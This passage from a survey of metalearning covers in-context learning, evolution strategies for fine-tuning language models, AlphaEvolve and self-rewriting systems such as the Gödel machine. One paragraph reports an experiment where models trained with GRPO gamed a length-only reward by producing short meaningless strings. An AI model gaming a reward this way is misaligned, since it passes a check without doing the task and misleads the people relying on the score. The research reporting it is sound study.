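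An advantage of the rewritten algorithms is that people can read them. When the search gained only 1.4% on a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the researchers read the winning program and found that it had kept a standard squared-error loss that almost all the other winners had replaced. They concluded that the search had stopped too early, so they restarted it from better code, which gave a gain of 27.3%. Nobody can diagnose DiscoRL like this, because its rule consists of 754,778 weights (Asystemoffields, *disco-103*). It's hard to say which method finds better rules. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, noted a "severe lack of comparison" between methods, and Li and colleagues compared their programs mainly with the hand-designed code they started from.

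DiscoRL has barely been used with language models. The developer of *disco-torch* used Disco103 to train a transformer with about 141,000 weights to write increasing sequences of eight digits, and reports 86% success. One of the example sequences is 0, 1, 5, 6, 5, 7, 8, 9. Six of its seven steps go up, which is also 86%, so the reported figure may be the share of steps that go up rather than the share of sequences that are correct throughout.

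A useful language model would be far harder to train this way. DiscoRL's agents make separate predictions for each possible action, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) at every step. Discovering a new rule on language models would also require differentiating through their updates. Kemaev and colleagues call it an open question whether the windowed method can work for networks with billions of weights.

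### In-context learning as metalearning

Disco103's weights are fixed, but its behaviour changes as it trains an agent because its meta-network is recurrent, carrying an internal state from one update to the next. Luo tested what this state contributes by multiplying all the rewards in the ball-catching game by a constant. With the state intact, agents learned well with rewards between a thousandth and a thousand times their usual size. When Luo reset the state to zero after every update, agents no longer learned well from rewards smaller than usual, so the state had helped the fixed rule adjust to the task.

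A network can do all of its learning in this way. In 2016, Yan Duan and colleagues introduced RL², which trains a recurrent network on many related tasks, with its past actions and rewards as input. The outer loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, which slowly changes the weights. The inner loop takes place in the network's activations, the temporary numbers it calculates as it runs.

Suppose each task has two slot machines, one that pays out 90% of the time and one that pays out 10% of the time, in random order. A network without memory can win only half the time on average. A network trained on many such tasks can learn to stay with a machine that pays and switch away from one that doesn't. Its first pull still wins half the time, but its second wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. The network stores this strategy in its weights and the result of the first pull in its activations.

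*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes the same effect and notes that learning can continue within a task while the weights stay constant. The procedure the network learns can differ greatly from the algorithm that trained it, for example by exploring differently or adjusting faster to new rewards. MAML, by contrast, changes the weights in its inner loop using a rule that people wrote.

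Language models adapt in a similar way when a prompt contains examples. Nearly all of them are transformers, whose attention layers let them use earlier tokens when processing each token. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described this adaptation as metalearning when they introduced GPT-3 in 2020. Pretraining is the outer loop, and adaptation to the prompt is the inner one. The developers did not have to write a separate set of tasks, because ordinary text is full of patterns that help predict what comes next. For instance, a model can better predict the next entry in a list if it detects that the list pairs English words with French ones.

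Experiments show that small transformers can learn from examples in this way. In 2022, Shivam Garg and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs, using a new random linear function for each sequence. Given examples from a function they had not seen, the transformers predicted its outputs about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a line.

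One explanation is that attention can perform a step of gradient descent. Suppose a prompt gives the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and then the input 3. If gradient descent fits y = wx to these pairs, starting at w = 0 with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.2, one step gives w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, so the prediction is 6. A simplified attention layer can get the same answer without changing any weights. It multiplies each example's output by the example's input and the new input, adds the results, and scales the sum by 0.2, which gives 0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6. The layer's weights only need to contain the 0.2, because the doubling rule comes entirely from the prompt.

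Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that this equivalence holds more generally for attention layers without the usual nonlinear step, and that simplified transformers trained on such problems behaved much like gradient descent. It is less clear whether large language models do the same. Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones often barely reduced a model's accuracy. In those cases, the examples mostly helped the model recognise a kind of task it had already learned in pretraining.

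In-context learning is the form of metalearning that most people already use. What the model learns this way exists only in its activations, so it is lost when the context ends. If software puts saved notes into a later prompt, the model has to adapt to them again.

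## Evolution strategies applied to the weights of language models

To make an improvement last beyond a language model's context, developers change the model's weights, nearly always by backpropagation. Evolution strategies instead update the weights using only the scores of randomly perturbed copies of the model. Researchers used them to train the optimiser VeLO, and since 2025 researchers have applied them directly to language models with billions of weights.

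### Estimating a gradient from scores

Let F(θ) be the score of a model with weights θ, where higher is better. The algorithm draws n random perturbations, ε₁ to εₙ, and multiplies them by σ, which sets how far the trials stray from θ. It scores each perturbed model and estimates the gradient of the score:

g = (1/(nσ)) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ)εᵢ

A model with a single weight θ illustrates the calculation. Its score is F(θ) = −(θ−3)², which is highest at θ = 3. With θ = 0, σ = 1 and the perturbations +1 and −1, the perturbed models score −4 and −16, so the gradient estimate is ½[(−4)(1) + (−16)(−1)] = 6. This matches the true gradient, −2(θ−3), at θ = 0. For more complicated functions the estimate is only approximate, but it requires only scores, so it works even when F has no gradient, for example because each answer is either right or wrong.

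The estimate gets noisier as the number of weights grows. Suppose the model has a second weight that doesn't affect the score. The perturbations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) still score −4 and −16, so the estimate is (6, 6), and the second weight moves as far as the first. With (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the estimate is (6, −6). A single pair isn't enough to tell which weight affected the score, but the errors cancel over many trials.

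A model with billions of weights has billions of these errors at every step. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculated their combined size for a simple case in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. If an update moves the weights a distance α along the true gradient, it also moves them about α√((d−1)/N) in random directions, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of perturbed models. For 7 billion weights and 30 models, the random movement is about 15,000 times as long as the movement along the gradient. Halving the random movement requires four times as many models.

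The method's main practical advantage is that its trials are easy to spread over many machines. Machines that train a model together by backpropagation have to exchange gradients, which contain a number for every weight. For a billion weights at two bytes each, that is 2 gigabytes. In an evolution strategy, the machines need to exchange only scores and random seeds, the short numbers that start a random-number generator. These take up a few bytes, and each machine can use the seeds to regenerate the others' perturbations.

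### Game players and training schedules

In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI used shared seeds to train small networks on up to 1,440 processor cores. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes, compared with 11 hours on a single 18-core machine. Networks trained for an hour on each of 51 Atari games did better on 23 and worse on 28 than the published results of A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that had trained for a day. Evolution strategies needed 3 to 10 times as much game data to match A3C on most games, but used less computation per game because they did not require backpropagation.

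Salimans and colleagues also argued that adding weights to a network does not necessarily make it harder to optimize with evolution strategies. The difficulty depends on how many directions in weight space affect the score, which may be far fewer than the number of weights. For example, duplicating every input to a linear model doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder, and with suitably smaller perturbations the algorithm behaves exactly as before.

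Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (*Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, 2017) applied evolution to training settings such as the learning rate. A population of models trains in parallel, and from time to time a model that is doing badly copies the weights and settings of a better one, then perturbs the settings. Between copies, the weights can still learn by gradient descent. Because the settings change during training, the search finds a schedule for them instead of one fixed value. The method improved machine translation and image generation.

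### Thirty copies of a language model

Few researchers expected evolution strategies to work on the full weights of a language model. Earlier experiments had used networks of at most a few million weights, with populations of about a thousand to more than 10,000 perturbed copies. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports fine-tuning models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights using only 30 copies per step.

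Each copy gave its most probable answer to every question, so differences in score came only from the weights. The algorithm then subtracted the average from each score and divided the result by the standard deviation. In the one-weight example, this turns −4 and −16 into +1 and −1, which keeps the direction of the update but makes its size independent of the scale of the scores. The software added the noise to the model one layer at a time, scored the model, then regenerated the same noise from its seed and subtracted it, so fine-tuning took little more memory than running the model.

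The main test was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and PPO. GRPO samples several answers to each question and uses backpropagation to make the above-average ones more likely. PPO is an older method that usually trains a second network to predict the reward. All the methods had the same number of training evaluations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the seven models, with the better of two GRPO versions.

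| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

These results probably understate what GRPO can do. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues at UC Berkeley (2026) compared Qiu's software with a different implementation of GRPO on two small models and four tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by about three or four points. On Countdown with the 1-billion-weight Llama, evolution strategies scored 15.2%, close to Qiu's figure, but GRPO scored 37.6%, more than twice its score in Qiu's experiments.

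Qiu and colleagues also reported less reward hacking with evolution strategies than with GRPO. They rewarded a model for giving answers about as long as the shortest correct one, without checking the content. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers penalised them for straying from the original model's behaviour. Models trained with evolution strategies did not, even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because the method favours regions of weights that score well on average, and a cheat that works only at one point adds little to that average. A cheat that works across a whole region would still score well, though, and the experiment covered only one task with four runs per setting.

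### EGGROLL: cheaper perturbations

Larger populations reduce the noise, but they are slow to evaluate on GPUs, the chips that run most language models. A GPU works fastest when it loads a weight matrix once and applies it to many inputs. If every copy of the model has its own randomly perturbed matrix, the chip spends most of its time loading weights from memory.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, avoided this with a method called EGGROLL. It builds each perturbation from two thin matrices, giving it a low rank. At rank one these are just two vectors, a and b. For a weight matrix W and an input x:

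(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(bᵀx)

Every copy uses the same W, and each copy's correction takes little computation. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, each copy needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The final update adds up many of these perturbations, so its rank can be higher than one. At large population sizes, this method made training billion-weight models about a hundred times as fast, reaching up to 91% of the speed of running them without training.

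Rank-one perturbations are also nearly as informative as full-rank ones. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated that using rank-one perturbations for a matrix of this size adds only 0.098% to the variance of the estimate. But they also constructed a function on which rank-one perturbations push the weights away from the best point.

Kaya and Hashemi then made EGGROLL more efficient. EGGROLL had scored every perturbation together with its opposite, as in the one-weight example. They instead compared each copy's score with the average of the others, which halved the evaluations needed per direction. With equal running time, their version did significantly better than the original in 11 of 14 tests on models of up to 14 billion weights, and significantly worse in none. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the gain for an 8-billion-weight model was 14.1 percentage points.

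Sarkar and colleagues mostly fine-tuned RWKV-7, a recurrent language model that needs less memory than a transformer to generate text. On Countdown, a version with 1.5 billion weights scored 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO after the same time on the same GPU. The choice of model helped EGGROLL, because the GPU could generate 1,024 answers at once with EGGROLL but only 64 with GRPO. The two methods performed similarly on Qwen transformers. EGGROLL also raised the score of a 14-billion-weight RWKV model on the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, from 7% to 33% in 12 hours on 32 GPUs. GRPO needed too much memory to run at that size, so there is no direct comparison.

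The researchers also trained a small language model from scratch using only 8-bit integers, which are hard to use with backpropagation. With 1,048,576 copies per step, the model predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same depth and width trained by ordinary gradient descent. However, its training took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. With two copies per step, it did much worse, so the small populations that work for fine-tuning don't seem to be enough for pretraining.

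### Why a few samples can be enough

Although the noise is 15,000 times as long as the useful movement, it is spread over billions of directions, and most of them may barely affect what a pretrained model does. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning such a model is a problem with few effective dimensions, like the linear model with duplicated inputs. The useful movements also add up from step to step, while the random ones partly cancel. After 100 steps in a constant direction, the useful movement is 100 times as long as after one step, but the noise is only about 10 times as long.

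Another possible explanation is that good models are common near a pretrained one. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that small random changes often make a large pretrained model better at a particular task, but very rarely do so in small models. A method that randomly perturbs the model many times, selects the best copies and combines their answers by vote was competitive with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies.

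Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced these gains but doubt the explanation. They left the weights unchanged, added a random bias to the model's output scores for each token, and did as well or better on most reasoning tasks. Much of the gain can therefore come from generating varied answers, selecting and voting, so the gain is poor evidence that many weight settings near the original are experts.

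Evolution strategies can find a direction of improvement even when every perturbed model scores worse than the original. In the one-weight example, the model at θ = 2.9 scores −0.01, while the perturbed models at 3.9 and 1.9 score −0.81 and −1.21. The model at 3.9 overshoots the best value, 3, but still scores higher than the one at 1.9, which moved away from it. The estimate ½(−0.81 + 1.21) = 0.2 therefore points towards 3, and it equals the true gradient.

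Dailey and colleagues, whose group includes Qiu, found the same thing in real language models. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 perturbed copies per step. Partway through training, almost every copy did worse than the original at each step, yet the original kept improving. When they made the perturbations small enough for some copies to beat the original on Sudoku, training slowed because the differences between copies were too small to distinguish from noise. Moving only towards the best of the 30 copies also worked less well than combining them all. The method differs from breeding because no copy survives, and the population is used to measure which direction to move the original's weights.

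### Does the noise damage other abilities?

Moving the weights in a direction that doesn't affect Countdown may still affect the model's other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With evolution strategies, Countdown performance levelled off after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, eventually to about 10% below its best value. The HellaSwag score stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. The study tested forgetting with only one training task and one other ability.

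Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, maths, chemistry and yes-or-no reading questions, both separately and in sequence. When each task was trained separately, 300 steps of evolution strategies gave higher accuracy than GRPO on all four. In sequence, 300 steps of evolution strategies per task badly damaged performance on earlier tasks, but with 100 steps per task, performance was about as stable as with GRPO.

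Even then, evolution strategies changed the model's other abilities. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 77.5% originally, 73.8% after training with evolution strategies, and 78.3% after training with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, evolution strategies raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3.

Hoy and colleagues explain the large movement as a random walk. Their theory predicts that noise alone moves the weights a distance of about α√(dT/N) after T steps. For their model, with 30 copies, α = 0.00075 and 100 steps, the predicted distance is about 87, and they measured 87.28. For all four tasks together, the formula gives 173, and they measured 173.00. Almost all of the movement under evolution strategies was therefore noise. GRPO moved the weights only 1.84.

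Whether this noise causes the forgetting is disputed. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the gains came from a small share of larger weight changes, and that most of the rest had little effect. With suitable training settings, their models largely kept their other abilities despite the drift. They attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting, since Abdi and colleagues trained on only 200 examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 per task. In the random-walk formula, drift depends on the number of steps and copies but not on the number of training examples, so an experiment that varied only the number of examples could help separate the two explanations.

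### One good answer or many different ones

The newest comparisons suggest that evolution strategies and GRPO have different strengths. Researchers measure Pass@1, the chance that a model's single answer is correct, and Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is correct. Suppose one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 40% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. The first has the higher Pass@1 (50% against 40%), but with 16 attempts per problem it still solves only half, while the second solves nearly all of them.

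Ba and colleagues compared evolution strategies with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO, using equal computation on models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights. GRPO had larger average gains with a single attempt (Pass@1), but evolution strategies did better with 16 or 32 attempts. In 15 of 18 comparisons after training on GSM8K, GRPO's models did worse than the untrained ones at both 16 and 32 attempts. GRPO tends to concentrate on answers a model is already likely to give, which makes rarer correct answers harder to reach. Ba and colleagues also trained models with one method and then the other to combine their strengths. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also studies evolution strategies as a way to widen the range of problems a model can solve, comparing them with reinforcement-learning models on maths. A wider range is more useful when a program can check the answers, as in mathematical proof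 or coding, than for a chatbot that gives one reply.

In all these experiments, the evolution strategy replaced only the gradient calculation. People chose the questions, wrote the program that scored the answers, set the size of the perturbations and decided when to train and when to stop. The method uses so little memory that a machine able to run a model could also fine-tune it, which is why Abdi and colleagues tested it as a way for models to keep learning after release. But a deployed model would also need a reliable score for its everyday work, and Countdown has one only because a few lines of code can check the arithmetic.

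## AlphaEvolve: language models as the source of variation

Evolution strategies vary a language model's weights at random. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps the weights fixed and uses the model as the source of variation. The model reads a program and writes a changed version, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which versions to develop further.

Random edits work better on weights than on code, because a small change to one weight usually alters a network's behaviour slightly, while a small change to a program usually breaks it. In the line "average = total / count", deleting any letter produces a name that the program doesn't recognise, and replacing the division with another operation gives a wrong answer. Many useful changes also need several edits at once. To add weight decay to an optimiser, a programmer has to change the line that calls the optimiser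 and define the strength of the decay elsewhere. The first edit alone crashes the program because the setting it uses doesn't exist, and the second alone has no effect. If random mutation produces each edit once in a million tries, it produces both together once in a trillion.

AutoML-Zero avoided some of this breakage by mutating whole instructions rather than letters, but it still had to test thousands of programs a second. A language model trained on large amounts of code can write both edits together and spell the names correctly. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) notes that the handwritten mutation rules used in earlier evolutionary methods are hard to design and can miss what matters in a particular field. The language model's general knowledge of programming and of the problem replaces those rules.

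Google DeepMind had already combined a language model with evolution in FunSearch (2023), which found new mathematical constructions and rules for packing items into bins. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples. It also works better with stronger models, whereas FunSearch did not benefit from larger ones.

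### How the loop works

The user supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes the evaluator, which can return more than one score.

At each step, AlphaEvolve takes a parent program and a few others for inspiration from its database, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. The user can add equations, research papers or advice to the prompt. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the parent program trains an image classifier that is right 86.2% of the time. The language model's response suggests that the network is too small, and contains edits that extend it from three blocks to six and replace the optimiser Adam with AdamW. Each edit gives the exact lines to find and their replacements.

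AlphaEvolve used two versions of Google's Gemini model: Flash, which produces many ideas quickly, and Pro, which is slower but sometimes produces better ones. A language model also wrote instructions for the prompts, and these instructions evolved in a separate database.

AlphaEvolve evaluates programs in stages, so that bad ones fail early. Suppose a full test takes 100 hours of computation, and a one-hour test eliminates 95 of every 100 candidates. Testing 100 candidates then takes 600 hours instead of 10,000. This matters because language models still often propose programs that don't work, and the only way to identify them is to run them.

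The database keeps varied programs as well as good ones, because a search that kept only the best program could get stuck on variations of one idea. The database draws on two older methods. MAP-Elites groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best in each group, so a short program can survive even if longer ones score higher. Island models let several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs.

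### Forty-eight multiplications

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Google published the constructions, so anyone can check these results.

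For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for a solution rather than the solution itself. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. Programs selected early made large gains from crude starting points, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments.

The most publicised result was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which takes 64 multiplications by the ordinary method. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve started with a standard gradient-based search program and made 15 successive changes to the program's optimiser, loss and settings. The improved program found a scheme with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers.

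Saving one multiplication is useful because each entry can itself be a matrix, so the saving compounds at every level. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices allows six levels, so the new scheme needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's ((48/49)⁶ ≈ 0.88).

*About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a MaplePrimes post published a week after the announcement, pointed out that Shmuel Winograd had a method with 48 multiplications in 1968, and that Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970. Their methods assume that ab = ba, which is true of ordinary numbers but not of matrices, so they can't be applied recursively to the blocks of a larger matrix. Novikov and colleagues mention this exception in a footnote. The new scheme also has limited practical value. It needs 1,264 additions before any optimisation, compared with 318 for Strassen's, and ordinary matrix multiplication is usually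 fastest because it uses memory better.

The claim that AlphaEvolve was first is also doubtful. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (2026), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic note that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in a paper dated November 2024. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still credits AlphaEvolve with the first such scheme over the complex numbers. AlphaEvolve's scheme does have an advantage over Kaporin's, which cannot work without complex numbers: Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found an equivalent of it that uses only rational numbers, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). Nobody has yet found a scheme with 47 multiplications that works for complex numbers.

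### Scheduling jobs and training Gemini

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. The figures that follow are Google's own measurements or its customers', without an outside audit.

Google's data centres assign each job to a machine with enough free processors and memory. If a job uses up a machine's processors but little of its memory, the remaining memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for ranking the available machines. Let c and m be the fractions of a machine's free processors and free memory that the job would use:

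score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 5 processors and 160 gigabytes free has c = 0.8 and m = 0.1 and scores about −9, so the job goes to the first machine. On the second, it would leave 144 gigabytes of memory with only one processor.

Google tested candidate rules in a simulator using records of past workloads, then checked the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used. After deployment, the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning partly because engineers can read and debug it.

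AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, or low-level routine, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel divides large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the tile size, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes, and engineers tested the rule on the other half. The kernel became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had accounted for roughly 5% of the training time.

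Google's accounts differ on how much engineering time this saved. Novikov and colleagues say that days of automated experiments replaced several months of work, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the figure as weeks of work.

AlphaEvolve made a GPU kernel for attention 32% faster. The kernel is used for running trained transformers rather than training them. Software compared each version's output with the original's on random inputs, and experts confirmed that the final code was correct for all inputs. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future TPU, although other design software independently found the same improvement.

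A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. It also listed uses in other fields and by customers, including these:

| Use | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Planning power flow in electricity grids | A neural network found workable solutions over 88% of the time, up from 14% |
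| Spanner, Google's database | 20% less extra writing to storage |
| Training a large transformer at Klarna, a payments company | Twice the training speed, with better model quality |
| Planning routes at FM Logistic, a logistics company | 10.4% more efficient |

These are the successes that Google chose to publish. Without the number of failed attempts, they don't show how often AlphaEvolve helps.

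### How far this is self-improvement

AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, found a faster kernel that shortened the training of later versions of Gemini. Novikov and colleagues describe this as Gemini optimising its own training process. The new kernel performs the same calculation as the old one, so it would make the next Gemini a better programmer only if Google used the saved time for more training or research.

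Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say each round of feedback takes months. They suggest training future models on what AlphaEvolve discovers, which could make the models more capable as well as cheaper.

People also did much of the work around the search. Engineers chose the kernel, collected the matrix shapes, decided to deploy the new code and ran Gemini's training. Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and advised on how to formulate them. They later worked with Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner on *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which describes AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems. The user typically supplied the evaluator for these problems.

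Writing an evaluator can take longer than running the search. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. Often they could state a requirement only after seeing a program that violated it. Customers of Google's cloud service have to do this work for their own problems, since they are told to bring a problem specification, an evaluator and a program that already works (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, 2025).

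In AlphaEvolve, the programs improve while the system that improves them stays mostly fixed. Google executives Kohli and Vahdat nevertheless refer to "self-improving algorithms" in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*. Gemini's weights are frozen during a search, and the search procedure is also fixed, except for the prompt instructions, which evolve. In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite its search procedure too, but kept the evaluator and the budget fixed.

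### Searching for better ways to train models

The same method can search for learning algorithms. In 2024, Chris Lu, Samuel Holt and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent loss functions for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. GPT-4 wrote a loss function as code, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-weight model with it and gave GPT-4 the resulting score before it wrote the next one. The best result, DiscoPOP, blends the usual logistic loss with an exponential one, in proportions that depend on how strongly the model favours the better answer. DiscoPOP also did well on tasks not used in the search, such as summarising text. As with Lion, the search changed one formula, and people chose the data, the model and the test.

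ASI-Evolve (2026) covers more of AI development: network designs, training data preparation and reinforcement-learning algorithms. It reports gains over human-designed baselines in all three, though people still set the aims.

### Training the model that proposes the changes

A language model with frozen weights can use earlier results only if they are in its prompt. ThetaEvolve (2025) and TTT-Discover (2026) also train the model during the search, so it gets better at proposing changes for that particular problem. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *PACEvolve++* that this training often takes 512 candidates per step. That is practical when each candidate can be checked in seconds, as with a mathematical construction, but not when every test involves training a network for hours.

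The training signal also has to suit the stage of the search. ThetaEvolve uses a form of GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If four candidates score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the best gets a value of 1.6. Late in a search, the scores might be 6.000, 6.001, 6.002 and 6.005, and the best would still get 1.6, although the difference may be only noise. TTT-Discover concentrates on exceptional candidates by weighting each one in proportion to e^(βR), where R is its score. With β = 1, the candidate that scored 6 in the first group would get 93% of the weight, so one lucky result can dominate the training.

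PACEvolve++ subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation, so small differences stay small. As the search narrows, it increasingly rewards a candidate for raising the best score in its group. It also has a smaller adviser model learn which ideas to try, while a stronger model with frozen weights writes the code. Otherwise, a good idea could get a low score because of a programming mistake, and the adviser would learn to avoid that idea.

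Yan and colleagues report better results and faster progress than with earlier methods on three tasks: distributing work within a large model, recommending products, and predicting which protein variants work best. But what the adviser learns is specific to each task, so these results don't show that it would be better at improving AI systems in general.

### Is evolution better than asking repeatedly?

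AlphaEvolve did worse on matrix multiplication and on the problem of touching spheres when Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same starting program every time. They were testing a version of a simpler method, asking the model for many programs and keeping the best, which might have worked as well because the model contributes so much. Removing the background information from the prompt also worsened the results on both problems.

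In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion. AlphaEvolve is not open source, so they tested a similar open system, ShinkaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. With a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. They also tried a method that shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and AlphaEvolve's published results on four.

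These comparisons are limited because Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. On the touching-spheres problem, AlphaEvolve reached 593, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. Evolution may therefore matter more in long searches that build on earlier gains. But Gideoni and colleagues think their results extend to larger budgets. They cite a 2026 study in which a very simple search was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

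The details of the evolutionary algorithm can also affect the results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that did better than ShinkaEvolve and another open system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems with equal budgets. This is evidence that some evolutionary searches work better than others, but not that evolutionary search works better than simple sampling.

A noisy evaluator can make any of these searches look better than it is. Gideoni and colleagues compared ways to design scaffolds for competition maths, using about 100 answers to score each scaffold. If 50 scaffolds all have a true accuracy of 50% and each answers 90 questions, the best will score about 62% by luck alone. In the experiments, the scaffolds found by search lost more than 10 percentage points on new questions. Asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer worked better than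 any of them. When the researchers retested promising scaffolds on more questions before choosing one, even independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote of ten answers.

How people set up the problem often mattered more than which search method they used. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of 26 circles in a square in all three runs when the prompt contained expert hints, but in only one of three without them. On a problem about uncertainty inequalities, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the other methods matched it. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to let programs search a larger class of functions, and every method they tested reached 0.3482.

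## The Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that rewrite their own code

A system that searches for improvements to its own code might, unlike AlphaEvolve, get better at searching with each success. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical system of this kind. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 is a related practical system that uses tests instead of mathematical proof to judge changes to its code.

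### Proof before change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One part works on the machine's task, such as steering a robot. The other searches for a proof that a particular rewrite of the program would bring higher utility than leaving the program alone. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's entire program, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which sets the value of each outcome. If the search finds a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

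If the machine leaves its program alone, it keeps searching, so the proof has to compare each rewrite with better ones the machine might find later. A change that helped now but blocked a much larger gain later would fail this test. The proof also has to cover the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, which is how Schmidhuber avoided the fixed outer loop that limits MAML.

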